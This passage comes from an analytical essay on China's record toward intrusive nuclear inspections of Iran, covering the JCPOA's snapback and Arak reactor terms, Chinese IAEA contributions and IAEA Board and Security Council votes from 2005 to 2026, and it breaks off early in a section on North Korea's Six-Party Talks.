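Sanctions normally need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. According to an interview published by Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, members of the negotiating group worried that one permanent member would use its veto to shield Iran. So they arranged for the Council to vote on whether sanctions should stay lifted.

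A state that believed Iran was in serious breach first had to use the deal's dispute process, which allowed 15 days in the Joint Commission, another 15 for review by foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board, and up to five more in the Commission. It could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the resolution failed, the provisions of six earlier resolutions came back into force at midnight after the thirtieth day. Without extensions, the process took about 65 days, or 89 if it began with a request to enter a workshop.

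China kept its veto but agreed to a procedure in which it could not use that veto to protect Iran. Vetoing the resolution to continue sanctions relief would bring the sanctions back. To keep them off, China needed nine votes in favour and no veto from any other permanent member. The United States, Britain or France, like China itself, could file a complaint against Iran and then veto continued relief, overriding the other 14 Council members.

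This fits poorly with the enforcement-limits view, because China accepted a penalty that it could not stop. Two features made the penalty easier to accept. Snapback was to expire after ten years, along with the rest of the resolution. Returning sanctions also would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran, provided that the business was consistent with the deal and the resolutions. This protection mattered to China as a large trading partner of Iran.

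China does not seem to have wanted snapback. The Diplomat's *What Did China Bring to the Iran Talks?* (2015) noted reports that both China and Russia opposed it. Ten years later, after the Europeans had used snapback, a dispute arose over who had devised it. Iran International's *Russia says Iran erred by agreeing to nuclear deal sanctions 'trap'* (2025) reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called it a legal trap and said Russia had "no grounds to object" once Iran accepted it. According to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, Lavrov attributed it largely to Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's foreign minister, who he said had settled it directly with the US secretary of state, John Kerry, while others "simply observed".

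Zarif answered that snapback had replaced a worse plan, proposed by Russia and France, to suspend the UN sanctions only six months at a time. According to Iran International, he said the final version was meant to stop any single country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions. The claim about extending sanctions is hard to reconcile with the text, since one veto was enough to restore them. Both men had reputations to protect by then, so neither account is reliable in detail, but neither gives China any part in designing snapback. China most likely disliked it, saw that Iran would accept it, and let it pass.

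Iran's consent would also largely explain why China accepted the inspection terms. If China had no grounds to object once Iran agreed, it was following Iran's wishes. The legal-principle view predicts this because it judges inspections by whether the inspected state consents. The alignment view predicts it too, because a friend of Iran had no reason to reject terms that Iran had accepted.

### China at the talks

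China's recorded requests were consistent and had little to do with inspection. Scott (2015), in *A Nuclear Deal with Chinese Characteristics*, traces China's proposals from 2013 onwards and finds its diplomacy bolder than in the 2009 to 2012 rounds. After the November 2013 interim agreement, the foreign ministry's arms control department published five principles for a comprehensive solution. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added a four-point proposal in spring 2015, and the ministry issued four more points that June.

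Their themes were political will, compromise, reciprocal steps and a package that settled the remaining issues together. The first of Wang's spring points treated the dispute as a problem of security and politics. Scott, citing the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, takes this to mean that a solution needed strategic trust, whereas the United States was pressing for transparency. That position is nearly the opposite of campaigning for inspections, but it is a reasonable one. If Iran wanted a nuclear option because it feared an American attack, counting its centrifuge rotors would not address that fear.

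Some of China's public proposals were rather empty. The Diplomat noted that one of the June points was that the parties should advance the negotiation in the next phase. It concluded that China's main role behind closed doors was to push back against the United States and Europe over sanctions relief. China wanted Iran to give up any ambition for nuclear weapons, but it joined Russia in seeking faster relief, especially from the UN arms embargo, which became one of the last issues to be settled. Wang described China as a mediator that could be fair because it was not at the centre of the dispute.

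Scott, however, describes a push in the diplomatic circles around the talks, from 2013 onwards, for China to play a greater role in IAEA inspections of Iran's military sites, where Tehran was most reluctant to admit foreigners. A Chinese offer to help inspect these sites would be much better evidence of support for inspection than any vote. But Scott does not say whether the idea came from Beijing, Tehran or Western diplomats looking for inspectors whom Iran might tolerate, and the adopted access procedure gives China no such role.

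China may have preferred that inspectors not look too closely at the past. From 1985 to 1997 it was Iran's main nuclear partner, supplying small research reactors and uranium and helping to design a plant for part of the enrichment process. Scott thinks this history probably influenced China's position on Iran's suspected weapons work and made China more interested in what Iran would do next. The JCPOA fitted that preference. Iran had until 15 October 2015 to do its part in clarifying the old questions, and the IAEA's Director General had until 15 December to give a final assessment. The six powers agreed in advance to submit a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue". Iran and the Obama administration had their own reasons for wanting the issue closed, so the clause cannot be attributed to China.

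### The Arak reactor

China's most substantial contribution was helping to rebuild the heavy-water research reactor that Iran was constructing at Arak. Reactors of this type run on natural uranium and produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Nuclear Engineering International gives the reactor's expected plutonium output as 10 kg, which the redesign would cut to less than 1 kg. The IAEA estimates that 8 kg is enough for a bomb.

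The deal let Iran keep the reactor. Iran would remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the core, and fill its openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify that the vessel was unusable. A new core would run on uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, at no more than 20 megawatts. The plutonium in its spent fuel would be about 78 per cent plutonium-239, well below weapons grade, and Iran would ship all the spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor ran.

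On the day the deal was concluded, Wang told reporters that China had proposed modifying Arak and would chair the working group on it jointly with the United States, according to China Daily's *China to play a key role in modification of Iran's Arak* (2015). He called this China's unique role in resolving the issue. That September he repeated that China was one of the group's two leaders and said it had done much preparatory work, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015). After talks in Beijing, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, confirmed China's leading role but not that China had proposed the modification.

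According to *China Firmly Supports the JCPOA on the Iranian Nuclear Issue* (2017), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China reported progress on the redesign to the Joint Commission in December 2017, and the commission's members praised the results. Scott writes in *China's Position on the Iran Nuclear Deal* that by 2018 the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation held the contract for the redesign, which was expected to be finished within three years. She adds that China would not want the contract jeopardised.

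China's role in redesigning the Arak reactor shows that it would commit engineers and prestige to limiting what Iran could make. A reactor that yields little plutonium, and none of weapons grade in normal operation, is a safeguard that works even when no inspector is present. Redesigning a reactor is different from promoting inspection, and a government that dislikes intrusion might well prefer it because it reduces how much anyone has to trust or check the reactor's owner.

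The Arak project included some inspection. The IAEA was to monitor the construction and report to the working group, which would confirm that Iran was building to the approved design. Through the working group, China would have helped to judge inspectors' findings about an Iranian site. While the old UN sanctions were still in force, any state supplying the project, including China, also had to obtain a right to verify where and how Iran used what it sent.

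### Money for the inspectors

The IAEA's extra work in Iran depended partly on voluntary contributions. In January 2016 its Director General, Yukiya Amano, asked member states for predictable long-term funding (UN News, 2016). China was among those that paid, announcing 1.5 million renminbi (then roughly €190,000) at the Joint Commission in December 2017. In September 2024 its delegation told the Board that it would make "another contribution" of 1.35 million renminbi to the Iran safeguards programme, according to Iran Watch's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the September Board of Governors Meeting* (2024). A year later Li (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 5*, announced the same amount again.

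These sums are small and far from enough to cover the inspectors' costs. Each of the later ones is worth more than €160,000. Ireland, with an economy a small fraction of the size of China's, gave €100,000 for the same purpose, according to the Irish government. In 2014 the agency had asked for about €5.5 million to cover six months of the interim deal, and the United States gave $1 million, according to a Reuters report carried by Ynet.

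The timing of China's payments is more revealing than the amounts. China still paid in September 2025, after the American withdrawal and the bombing, when it no longer had a bargain to complete. In his speech that month, Li called for "strict international verification" under the IAEA and opposed the European attempt to restore sanctions. The 2024 speech similarly combined money for the inspectors with a warning that pressure in the Board would make Iran less cooperative. This combination of support for inspection and opposition to pressure matches the enforcement-limits view almost exactly.

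The 2017 gift can also be read more modestly, as a gesture towards the deal. The Chinese official who announced it said that it embodied China's political support for the JCPOA. When the deal came under attack in 2018, China's foreign ministry defended it by pointing out that it contained the strictest monitoring measures, as Scott recounts. Inspection was then the best argument for an agreement that China wanted to keep for several reasons. Even so, the later payments went to monitoring that had outlasted most of the deal, and they are the clearest sign that China wanted some inspection to continue for its own sake.

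### What acceptance cost China

China arguably gave up nothing by accepting the terms. The inspectors went to Natanz, in Iran, and the no-precedent clause kept the terms from being extended to other countries. In return, China could expect open trade with a country that had supplied 9 per cent of its imported crude oil in 2014, and it got a reactor contract. On this argument, China's acceptance is weak evidence of its attitude to intrusive inspection, because only Iran had to submit to it.

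The JCPOA also restricted China directly. No party could supply listed nuclear goods to Iran without prior approval through a procurement channel. Any member of the working group that reviewed proposals, including the United States, could hold one up by disapproving, and the Joint Commission could approve it on appeal only by consensus. Washington could therefore stop a Chinese company's nuclear sale to Iran. For years China had protested when the US Treasury used American law to penalise Chinese firms over such exports. Under the deal, it accepted that the United States could block the same kind of trade, but it gained an equal right to block American sales, and UN sanctions had already largely closed the market.

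China agreed that others could outvote it, which is the stronger evidence that it accepted the intrusive inspections themselves and not just a deal that happened to contain them. It gave up its ability to block access to undeclared sites, though most other decisions still required consensus, and it voted for a sanctions procedure that it could not veto. If the West had used either power, it would have damaged China's relations with Iran. A government that considered the inspections symbolic would have had little reason to take that risk, or would have asked for consensus on access too. There is much less evidence that China promoted intrusive inspections, since its payments were small and its work on the Arak reactor was mainly about design.

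However, the five-vote rule could have let China benefit from an inspection while opposing it. China could have voted against the inspection in the Joint Commission, let the Western members order it, and kept Tehran's goodwill. Snapback similarly allowed sanctions to return without China voting for them. Both rules fit the view that China free-rides on other countries' firmness. The timing also supports the alignment view. NIAC points out that in 2015 China and Russia had functional relations with Washington and shared its interest in limiting Iran's programme.

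After the United States withdrew in May 2018, the Joint Commission's remaining Western members could not compel access unless China or Russia voted with them, so China could no longer count on being outvoted. A Chinese vote to open an Iranian site against Iran's wishes would have been the best evidence that China supported intrusive inspection, and a refusal would have been nearly as informative. But the Commission's work was confidential, and it shared even recorded votes only with its members.

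## China's votes on Iran, 2005 to 2026

The Joint Commission's members voted in secret, but the Security Council votes in public, and diplomats usually tell reporters how each country voted in the IAEA Board's closed meetings. The Council and Board votes show what China did when Iran withheld something from inspectors, so they are a harder test of its support for inspection than the terms it accepted when Iran was willing to accept them too. China backed every resolution against Iran that came to a vote in either body from 2006 to 2012, and has opposed every one since June 2020.

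The table lists the Board's contested resolutions, with tallies in the order for, against, abstaining. It omits those that the Board adopted without a vote, including the December 2015 resolution that closed the inquiry into Iran's past weapons work.

| Date | What the Board did | Tally | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22–1–12 | Abstained |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | For |
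| 27 November 2009 | Urged Iran to stop building the newly revealed Fordow plant | 25–3–6 | For |
| 18 November 2011 | Voiced concern about suspected weapons research | 32–2–1 | For |
| 13 September 2012 | Called for the access that inspectors had requested to suspect sites | 31–1–3 | For |
| 19 June 2020 | Called for access to two undeclared sites | 25–2–7 | Against |
| 8 June 2022 | Called on Iran to explain uranium traces | 30–2–3 | Against |
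| 17 November 2022 | Declared answers, access and samples "essential and urgent" | 26–2–5 | Against |
| 5 June 2024 | Repeated those demands | 20–2–12 | Against |
| 21 November 2024 | Repeated them and asked for a comprehensive report | 19–3–12 | Against |
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Against |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded an account of enriched uranium and of the bombed sites | 19–3–12 | Against |
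| 10 June 2026 | Demanded full information and access | 21–3–10 | Against |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | Against |

The Board made its second finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025, in resolution GOV/2025/38. The news agency AP and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* date the finding to June 2025, as do four Western governments in a statement covered by Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026, but in that month the Board regretted Iran's "failure to remedy" its non-compliance over the previous 12 months, which presupposes an earlier finding. The finding therefore came before the strikes and could not have been a response to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors afterwards.

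### Voting against a partner

China and Russia abstained in September 2005 when the Board found that Iran's years of undeclared nuclear work breached its safeguards agreement. In January 2006 Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment research. At the end of that month the foreign ministers of the Council's five permanent members and Germany agreed in London that the Board should report Iran to the Council, and that the Council would take no action until March. A few days later China voted for the referral, a step it now says offers no way out.

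The Council's votes followed. This table also includes the later ones, in the same order of for, against, abstaining.

| Date | Proposal | Tally | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2006 | Resolution 1696: order Iran to suspend enrichment | 14–1–0 | For |
| 23 December 2006 | Resolution 1737: first sanctions | 15–0–0 | For |
| 24 March 2007 | Resolution 1747: ban Iranian arms exports, freeze more assets | 15–0–0 | For |
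| 3 March 2008 | Resolution 1803: further sanctions | 14–0–1 | For |
| 27 September 2008 | Resolution 1835: repeat the demands, no new sanctions | 15–0–0 | For |
| 9 June 2010 | Resolution 1929: wider sanctions and a panel of experts | 12–2–1 | For |
| 20 July 2015 | Resolution 2231: endorse the nuclear deal | 15–0–0 | For |
| 14 August 2020 | US draft: extend the arms embargo | 2–2–11 | Against |
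| 19 September 2025 | Draft: continue sanctions relief | 4–9–2 | For |
| 26 September 2025 | Chinese and Russian draft: extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4–9–2 | For |
| 17 September 2026 | US draft: extend the panel of experts | 11–2–2 | Against (veto) |
| 27 October 2026 | Procedural vote: hold a meeting on Iran | 11–2–2 | Against |

The early resolutions, best known for their sanctions, also contained inspection orders. Resolution 1737 required Iran to give the agency whatever access it requested to verify the suspension of enrichment and settle its open questions. Resolution 1929 required prompt access to all the sites, equipment, people and documents the agency requested. Neither Iran's safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol gives inspectors that much access. China voted for both resolutions even though Iran rejected the inspection orders.

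These votes are the best evidence that China can support inspection even after the host refuses it. They rule out the looser version of the legal-principle view, in which China backs only visits the host currently accepts. A legalist could answer that Iran consented to the Council's authority when it joined the United Nations, but that consent would also cover a new Council order, so it cannot explain why China now wants the Council to leave Iran alone.

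The votes also count against a strong version of the enforcement-limits view, since China supported four rounds of sanctions on a government that sold it oil. A weaker version is still consistent with the record. China and Russia bargained for months to soften the drafts, and Resolution 1929 left Iran's oil sales untouched, so China could vote for the sanctions and keep buying oil. China's votes also didn't get inspectors into any site that Iran had closed to them, because Iran disobeyed the resolutions.

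### What changed before 2020

The Board held no contested vote on Iran between September 2012 and June 2020. During that time, the United States left the nuclear deal, its relations with China worsened, and China drew closer to Iran.

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and then restored sanctions that also hit foreign companies doing business with Iran. In July the first large American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. That December Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of US prosecutors, who accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. China and Iran were also becoming closer partners. Xi visited Tehran in January 2016, a week after the deal took effect, and the two governments announced a "comprehensive strategic partnership". In 2021 they signed a 25-year cooperation agreement. Iran joined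 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2023 and the BRICS group in 2024, and China is a leading member of both.

If China changed its position before the United States abandoned the deal, that would favour the alignment view, but a change only afterwards would leave room for a legal explanation. The votes can't show which happened, because the American withdrawal and the tariffs came within two months of each other, both in the long gap between the Board's votes.

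Later events offer a little evidence about why China voted as it did. The Biden administration was trying to return to the deal from 2021, yet China voted against both resolutions of 2022. (American sanctions were still in force, so a defender of China could say that the original wrong continued.) In 2026 Xi hosted Donald Trump in Beijing, and China still opposed the American-backed resolutions of that June and September. If relations with Washington had been the main influence on its vote, China would probably have at least abstained that year. Ties with Tehran, or anger at the war, probably mattered more.

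Russia voted the same way as China in every vote in both tables, which complicates any interpretation of China's votes. This would be expected if China follows Russia's lead, which Alterman described as the conventional wisdom, but also if the two governments have the same grievances against Washington. Distinguishing these explanations would require a vote on which China and Russia split, and there hasn't been one on Iran.

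### Two undeclared sites

China's vote against the June 2020 resolution is the most useful single vote for judging its support for intrusive inspection. Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution after Iran had refused for more than four months to let inspectors into two places where the agency suspected undeclared nuclear work in the early 2000s. The resolution called for access and contained no penalty or referral. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so the agency had a right to seek access to undeclared places. Nobody had yet bombed Iran's nuclear plants.

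China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, gave the reasons three days later, in remarks reported by Iran's state broadcaster in Press TV's *China does not approve of further tension over Iran nuclear program* (2020). He said China supported the agency in verifying Iran's compliance in an "objective, professional and neutral manner" and opposed politicising its work. He also said that the agency itself had described the matter as neither urgent nor a proliferation risk, and that Iran was ready to resolve it through dialogue. China's mission in Vienna warned that the resolution could have "huge implications" for the nuclear deal.

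That same week, Dai (2020), in *Statement by the Councilor DAI Huaicheng at the IAEA Board of Governors*, thanked Iran and the agency for their "full cooperation". He was speaking about a different report, on the nuclear deal, and could correctly cite its conclusion that Iran had not diverted any declared material. But that conclusion did not cover the undeclared sites in dispute.

China had stronger grounds for worry than the phrase about politicisation suggests. Washington wanted the Council to extend the arms embargo on Iran, and it claimed a right to trigger snapback although it had left the deal. Wang Yi had written to the UN Secretary-General and the Council's president on 8 June to oppose both. A Board resolution against Iran would have helped Washington pursue these measures, which it tried without success in August. Washington had also just ended the waiver that let foreign companies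 work on the Arak reactor without facing American sanctions. Dai called this the latest American effort to undermine the deal. China held the main contract at Arak, so it also had a commercial grievance.

Still, China's 2020 vote is hard to reconcile with its vote in September 2012. Both times, the Board asked Iran to open places that inspectors connected with old, undeclared work, and Iran had a legal duty to cooperate, chiefly under Resolution 1929 in 2012 and under the Additional Protocol in 2020. China voted for the 2012 request and against the 2020 one. Iran's obligations do not explain the change, and neither does a penalty, because the 2020 text had none.

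The difference in 2020 was that the United States had broken its side of the 2015 deal. Dai spoke of restoring a "balance between the rights and obligations" of the deal, and China's vote can be read as a belief that inspection is half of an exchange, in which Iran opens its sites, the other side lifts sanctions, and Iran owes less if the sanctions return. That position is coherent for the extra terms of 2015. It fits poorly with Iran's obligations to the agency under the ordinary safeguards agreement, which apply whether or not anyone trades with Iran, and with the votes of 2006 to 2012, when China supported demands for access without any such bargain in place.

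In August 2020 Iran agreed to admit inspectors to both sites, where they took samples and found traces of uranium. So the resolution did not wreck cooperation as China had feared, although Iran's agreement may owe more to Grossi, who went to Tehran to negotiate the visits, than to the Board.

### Less access, and no objection

Six months later Iran reduced what inspectors could do. A law its parliament passed in December 2020 required the government to stop voluntary inspection measures if American sanctions remained. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the special monitoring terms of the 2015 deal. Grossi had flown to Tehran days earlier and secured a temporary arrangement under which some of the agency's equipment would keep recording while Iran kept the recordings.

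Britain, France and Germany said that they "deeply regret" Iran's decision. Russia's ambassador in Vienna hoped that the suspension would not last long. A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Wang Wenbin, about both reactions, and his reply appears in Global Times' *China has made great efforts and played a key role to bring* (2021). Wang, who expressed neither regret nor hope for a quick reversal, said that an American return to the deal and the lifting of sanctions were key, and that China appreciated the temporary arrangement and wanted it "faithfully implemented".

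China supported the inspection that remained but did not ask Iran to restore what it had withdrawn. Iran had never ratified the Protocol, so China could regard the suspension as a lawful, if regrettable, response to the American breach, but Wang did not make that argument. China was more accommodating to Iran than Russia was on this occasion, which is some evidence that it does not simply follow Moscow.

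China's position hardened slightly over the next months. In February Wang had spoken of a "synchronized and reciprocal" return to the deal by both sides. By 11 June, Dai wanted the United States to lift its sanctions first and Iran to resume full compliance "on this basis" (Dai 2021, *Statement by Minister Counselor Dai Huaicheng at IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Under that sequence, inspectors would regain their access only after the United States had lifted its sanctions. Dai also said that Iran "continues to accept" monitoring, less than four months after Iran had ended the most intrusive part of it.

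The four resolutions of 2022 and 2024 dealt mainly with uranium traces, including those from the sites that Iran had opened in 2020. AP reported that Iran had given no "technically credible answers" since 2019 about where the material came from and where it was now. The inquiry was based on Iran's basic safeguards agreement, so the fate of the 2015 deal did not affect it. In November 2022 China voted against a resolution in which the Board went further and declared that explanations, access and samples were "essential and urgent". The Board used that phrase to invoke its power to call on a state to act at once, which Iran had accepted in the 1970s.

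China voted against these resolutions with Russia and, in the second vote of 2024, Burkina Faso. It could have abstained, as it had in 2005 and as other governments with doubts about Western motives did in these years. Support for the resolutions fell from 30 votes in June 2022 to 19 in November 2024, while abstentions rose from 3 to 12. A government that approved of the inspections but disliked the drafting could have abstained alongside others.

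The strongest support for China's votes comes from Iran's reactions. Within a day of the June 2022 vote, Iran was removing 27 of the agency's cameras. After the November vote, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, a short step from weapons grade. Each time the agency could see less, as China's diplomats had said it would. But this argument is uncomfortable to rely on because Iran chose how to react, and if retaliation shows that a resolution was a mistake, a state can protect itself from criticism by retaliating every time.

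### The end of Resolution 2231

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach of the nuclear deal. Their notice started the 30-day snapback procedure, in which China could not use its veto to protect Iran. On 11 September Li told the Board that the move could have "unpredictable and catastrophic consequences", and he backed extending Resolution 2231 to give diplomacy more time. China voted on 19 September to continue sanctions relief and on 26 September for its joint draft with Russia, which would have postponed the resolution's expiry by six months. Only Pakistan and Algeria voted with China and Russia each time, and the old sanctions returned at the end of the month.

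China says that the UN sanctions on Iran did not return. According to Xinhua's *中方反对在安理会强推恢复对伊朗制裁* (2026), a report on a later Council vote, China's UN ambassador Fu Cong holds that Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue. The resolution was due to expire on that date unless a state had successfully used snapback first, so China's claim depends on whether the European notice was valid.

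Sun Lei, Fu's deputy, told the General Assembly that the notice was "flawed both legally and procedurally", according to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said that the three European governments had not met their own obligations under the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. The first complaint reflects a respectable legal idea that a party in breach of an agreement should not profit from its remedies. After 2018 European companies largely stopped trading with Iran for fear of American penalties, and Iran got few of the economic benefits it had bargained for.

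The Europeans have a good answer on procedure, since they had opened the dispute process in January 2020. The wording of Resolution 2231 also favours them. It lets any participant in the deal start snapback by reporting what it believes to be significant non-performance, and does not require anyone to rule on whether that belief is correct. No court has decided the matter. China's objection also changed. In 2020 China told the United States that it could not use snapback because it had left the deal. China could not use that reason against Britain, France and Germany in 2025, because they had stayed in.

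The dispute over snapback affects inspections as well as sanctions. If snapback worked, Resolution 1929 is in force again, including its order that Iran give inspectors prompt access to every site, document and person they ask for. If it failed, as China maintains, that order, the widest inspection mandate China ever voted for, is no longer in force. The agency doesn't seem to accept China's position. In November 2026 Grossi said that he could not report on how Iran was carrying out the relevant Council resolutions because inspectors lacked access, according to an Arabic newspaper report, Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. He would have had little reason to cite the lack of access if he thought the resolutions had lapsed.

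### The strikes as a reason for refusal

China has had a stronger argument since June 2025. Fu told the Council on 27 October 2026 that the United States and Israel had twice attacked Iranian facilities under IAEA safeguards, and that those attacks were the direct reason inspectors could not work there, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, *中方呼吁各方推进美伊止战促谈* (2026).

He is largely right about the facts of June 2025. Until the strikes, the agency was still measuring Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium, and it put the most sensitive part, enriched to 60 per cent, at 440.9 kilograms. Grossi told AP this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Murphy reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Nobody outside Iran has verified the material since. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the agency has acknowledged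 that the attacks "created an unprecedented situation". It is fair for China to point out that the United States helped to destroy the conditions for inspection and then sponsored resolutions about their absence.

It is less clear whether the second war did similar damage. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* says that the two countries have launched no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025, but Gulf News and Asharq Al-Awsat both report attacks on nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The reports may be consistent if the 2026 attacks were not "major". Grossi spoke in October of sites damaged by strikes "this year or last", which supports China's claim that there were two rounds of strikes, though the two were probably not of equal weight.

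Inspectors are still outside the bombed sites. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, called safe access "materially impossible", the Arms Control Association reports. The four Western governments replied in November that Grossi had repeatedly said no current technical reason prevents it. Other Iranian officials have undercut Najafi by treating access as something an agreement could settle, which implies that rubble isn't what keeps the sites closed. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's demands.

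Danger might still justify a delay. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, a strongly partisan Iranian account, reports Tehran's fear that the United States would use inspectors' findings to choose new targets. As with the reports that Iran withholds, this is a reason to keep the information secret more than to refuse inspectors access. Yet according to the four governments' statement, since February 2026 Iran has admitted inspectors only to Bushehr, a working power reactor that the strikes left undamaged.

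China's argument fails most clearly as an explanation of its own votes. Six of its nine votes against Board resolutions since 2020 came before the first strikes, including its vote on 12 June 2025 against finding Iran in non-compliance, the day before Israel attacked. The strikes gave China a better reason for a position it already held. They may also have made an abstention less likely, because a yes vote would now have looked like approval of the bombing. But China's record up to 2024 was enough to predict every later vote correctly.

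### The referral and the veto

In its resolution of 10 June 2026, the Board demanded cooperation, complete information about the enriched uranium, and access. It warned that it was ready to take further action but did not make a referral. China, Russia and Niger voted no in the vote, which came hours after American aircraft had struck Iran early that morning. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, to take effect in phases, and when the referral came up in September, Li made the memorandum central to his case against it. "Now that the door to negotiations has been opened, it should not be closed," he said, according to Global Times.

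This was a sensible argument about timing, and the resolution's sponsors partly shared its aim. Their text called on Iran to join talks "without preconditions", Gulf News reported. But the memorandum could help inspectors only if it gave them access. Sun asked the Council a day later for the memorandum's prompt implementation, but in the published accounts of their speeches, neither Li nor Sun said what it required Iran to open. By November the talks had stalled and the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors.

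The Board reported Iran on 9 September, and the Council took up Iran's programme the next day. China and Russia voted against holding the meeting. After they lost the vote, Sun complained that some members were "disregarding the difficulties Iran faces in restoring safeguards and verification", according to Xinhua's *China calls for political settlement of Iranian nuclear issue* (2026). He asked the United States for a clear commitment not to use force again.

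A week later China and Russia vetoed a United States draft to extend until September 2027 the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the draft and two abstained. Fu said that reviving sanctions in the Council would damage its unity and obstruct diplomacy. The panel investigates smuggling and banned trade and has no right to enter Iranian nuclear sites, so the veto did not directly weaken IAEA inspections, but it ended the work of a body that China had voted to create in 2010.

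The veto is consistent with China's legal claim that the old sanctions never came back, since sanctions that aren't in force need no monitors. It is equally consistent with China, a large buyer of Iranian oil, not wanting a UN panel to report on Iranian trade. Sun told the General Assembly on 1 October that China had "no selfish interests" in the issue and always used its veto with the "utmost caution". The second claim has some truth in general, because China vetoes far less often than Russia or the United States. The first is hard to believe because China is Iran's biggest customer, although having an interest doesn't make its legal argument wrong.

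On 27 October the Council met on Iran again, at the request of Western members and Bahrain. Russia demanded a procedural vote, in which no veto applies, and China supported it. They lost by 11 votes to two with two abstentions, according to Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس*, a report in a hardline Iranian newspaper. Fu's speech was friendlier to inspection than the vote suggests. He wanted the agency's staff and Iran to settle their problems through dialogue, and he asked Washington to renounce force so that safeguards could operate without military threats. China Daily's *China calls for balanced approach to Iran nuclear issue* (2026) reports that he also told Iran to fulfil its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

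Fu also made a much larger demand, that both the Council and the IAEA end their consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue because Resolution 2231 had expired. Iran's safeguards agreement would remain, and the agency's staff could still write letters and ask for visits. But if Iran refused, the Council and the IAEA's Board, the two bodies that can respond, would no longer be discussing the issue. China does not seem to apply the demand to every meeting, since it still speaks in the Board's debates on Iran's safeguards agreement.

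The Board met again in November and seems not to have voted on Iran, as neither Murphy nor ABNA24 mentions a resolution. On 18 November China joined Iran and Russia in a statement, which Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* quotes. (Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, but Israel National News gives the same account of the terms.) The three governments said that verification could fully resume only after the attacks and all threats of new ones had ended and Iran had "credible assurances" that neither would recur.

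These conditions go beyond what China asked for in September, when it called guarantees indispensable for the further development of cooperation. Neither the agency nor Iran can meet them, because they depend on what the United States and Israel do. A hostile government could keep inspectors out of Iran indefinitely by continuing to threaten it. Five days earlier, the agency had suggested an easier approach, encouraging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in. That was much closer to the dialogue that Fu had recommended in October, but China endorsed the conditions.

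## Inspection of North Korea in the Six-Party Talks

As chair of the Six-Party Talks, China drafted much of the text, whereas on Iran it mostly voted on texts that other governments had written. In the talks, it therefore had to choose which powers inspectors would get. But all six governments had to agree, including North Korea's, so the verification rules that China drafted in December 2008 were partly a guess at what everyone could sign.

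### Promises to verify, 2005 to 2007

The talks produced their first joint statement on 19 September 2005 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China*, 2005). The six governments set the goal of "verifiable denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula in a peaceful manner". North Korea committed to giving up its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and to returning "at an early date" to the NPT and to IAEA safeguards. The parties set no date for the return and did not define "verifiable".

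They also applied the word to the whole peninsula, and North Korea used this. In July 2008 its foreign minister, Pak Ui-chun, said, "All parties are subjected to verification," according to a Korea Herald story in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 25 July, 2008* (2008). North Korea had long wanted inspectors to check South Korea too.

The next agreement, of 13 February 2007, followed North Korea's first nuclear test and six days of bargaining in Beijing. The Washington Times (2007) reported that China crafted the document. North Korea had 60 days to shut down and seal Yongbyon, the complex where it made its plutonium. It also had to invite IAEA staff back for "all necessary monitoring and verifications as agreed between IAEA and the DPRK [North Korea]" (Nautilus Institute, *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement*). This wording is broad, but "as agreed" lets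 North Korea decide what is necessary. The American Society of International Law noted the qualification at the time in *Six-Party Talks Produce Action Plan on North Korean Nuclear Disarmament*.

The wording was good enough for this narrow job. In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that it had worked out an "ad hoc" arrangement with North Korea. In July 2007 inspectors confirmed that five facilities had shut down, and they installed seals and surveillance equipment. But a seal can only show that nobody has restarted a plant, not what the plant made before.

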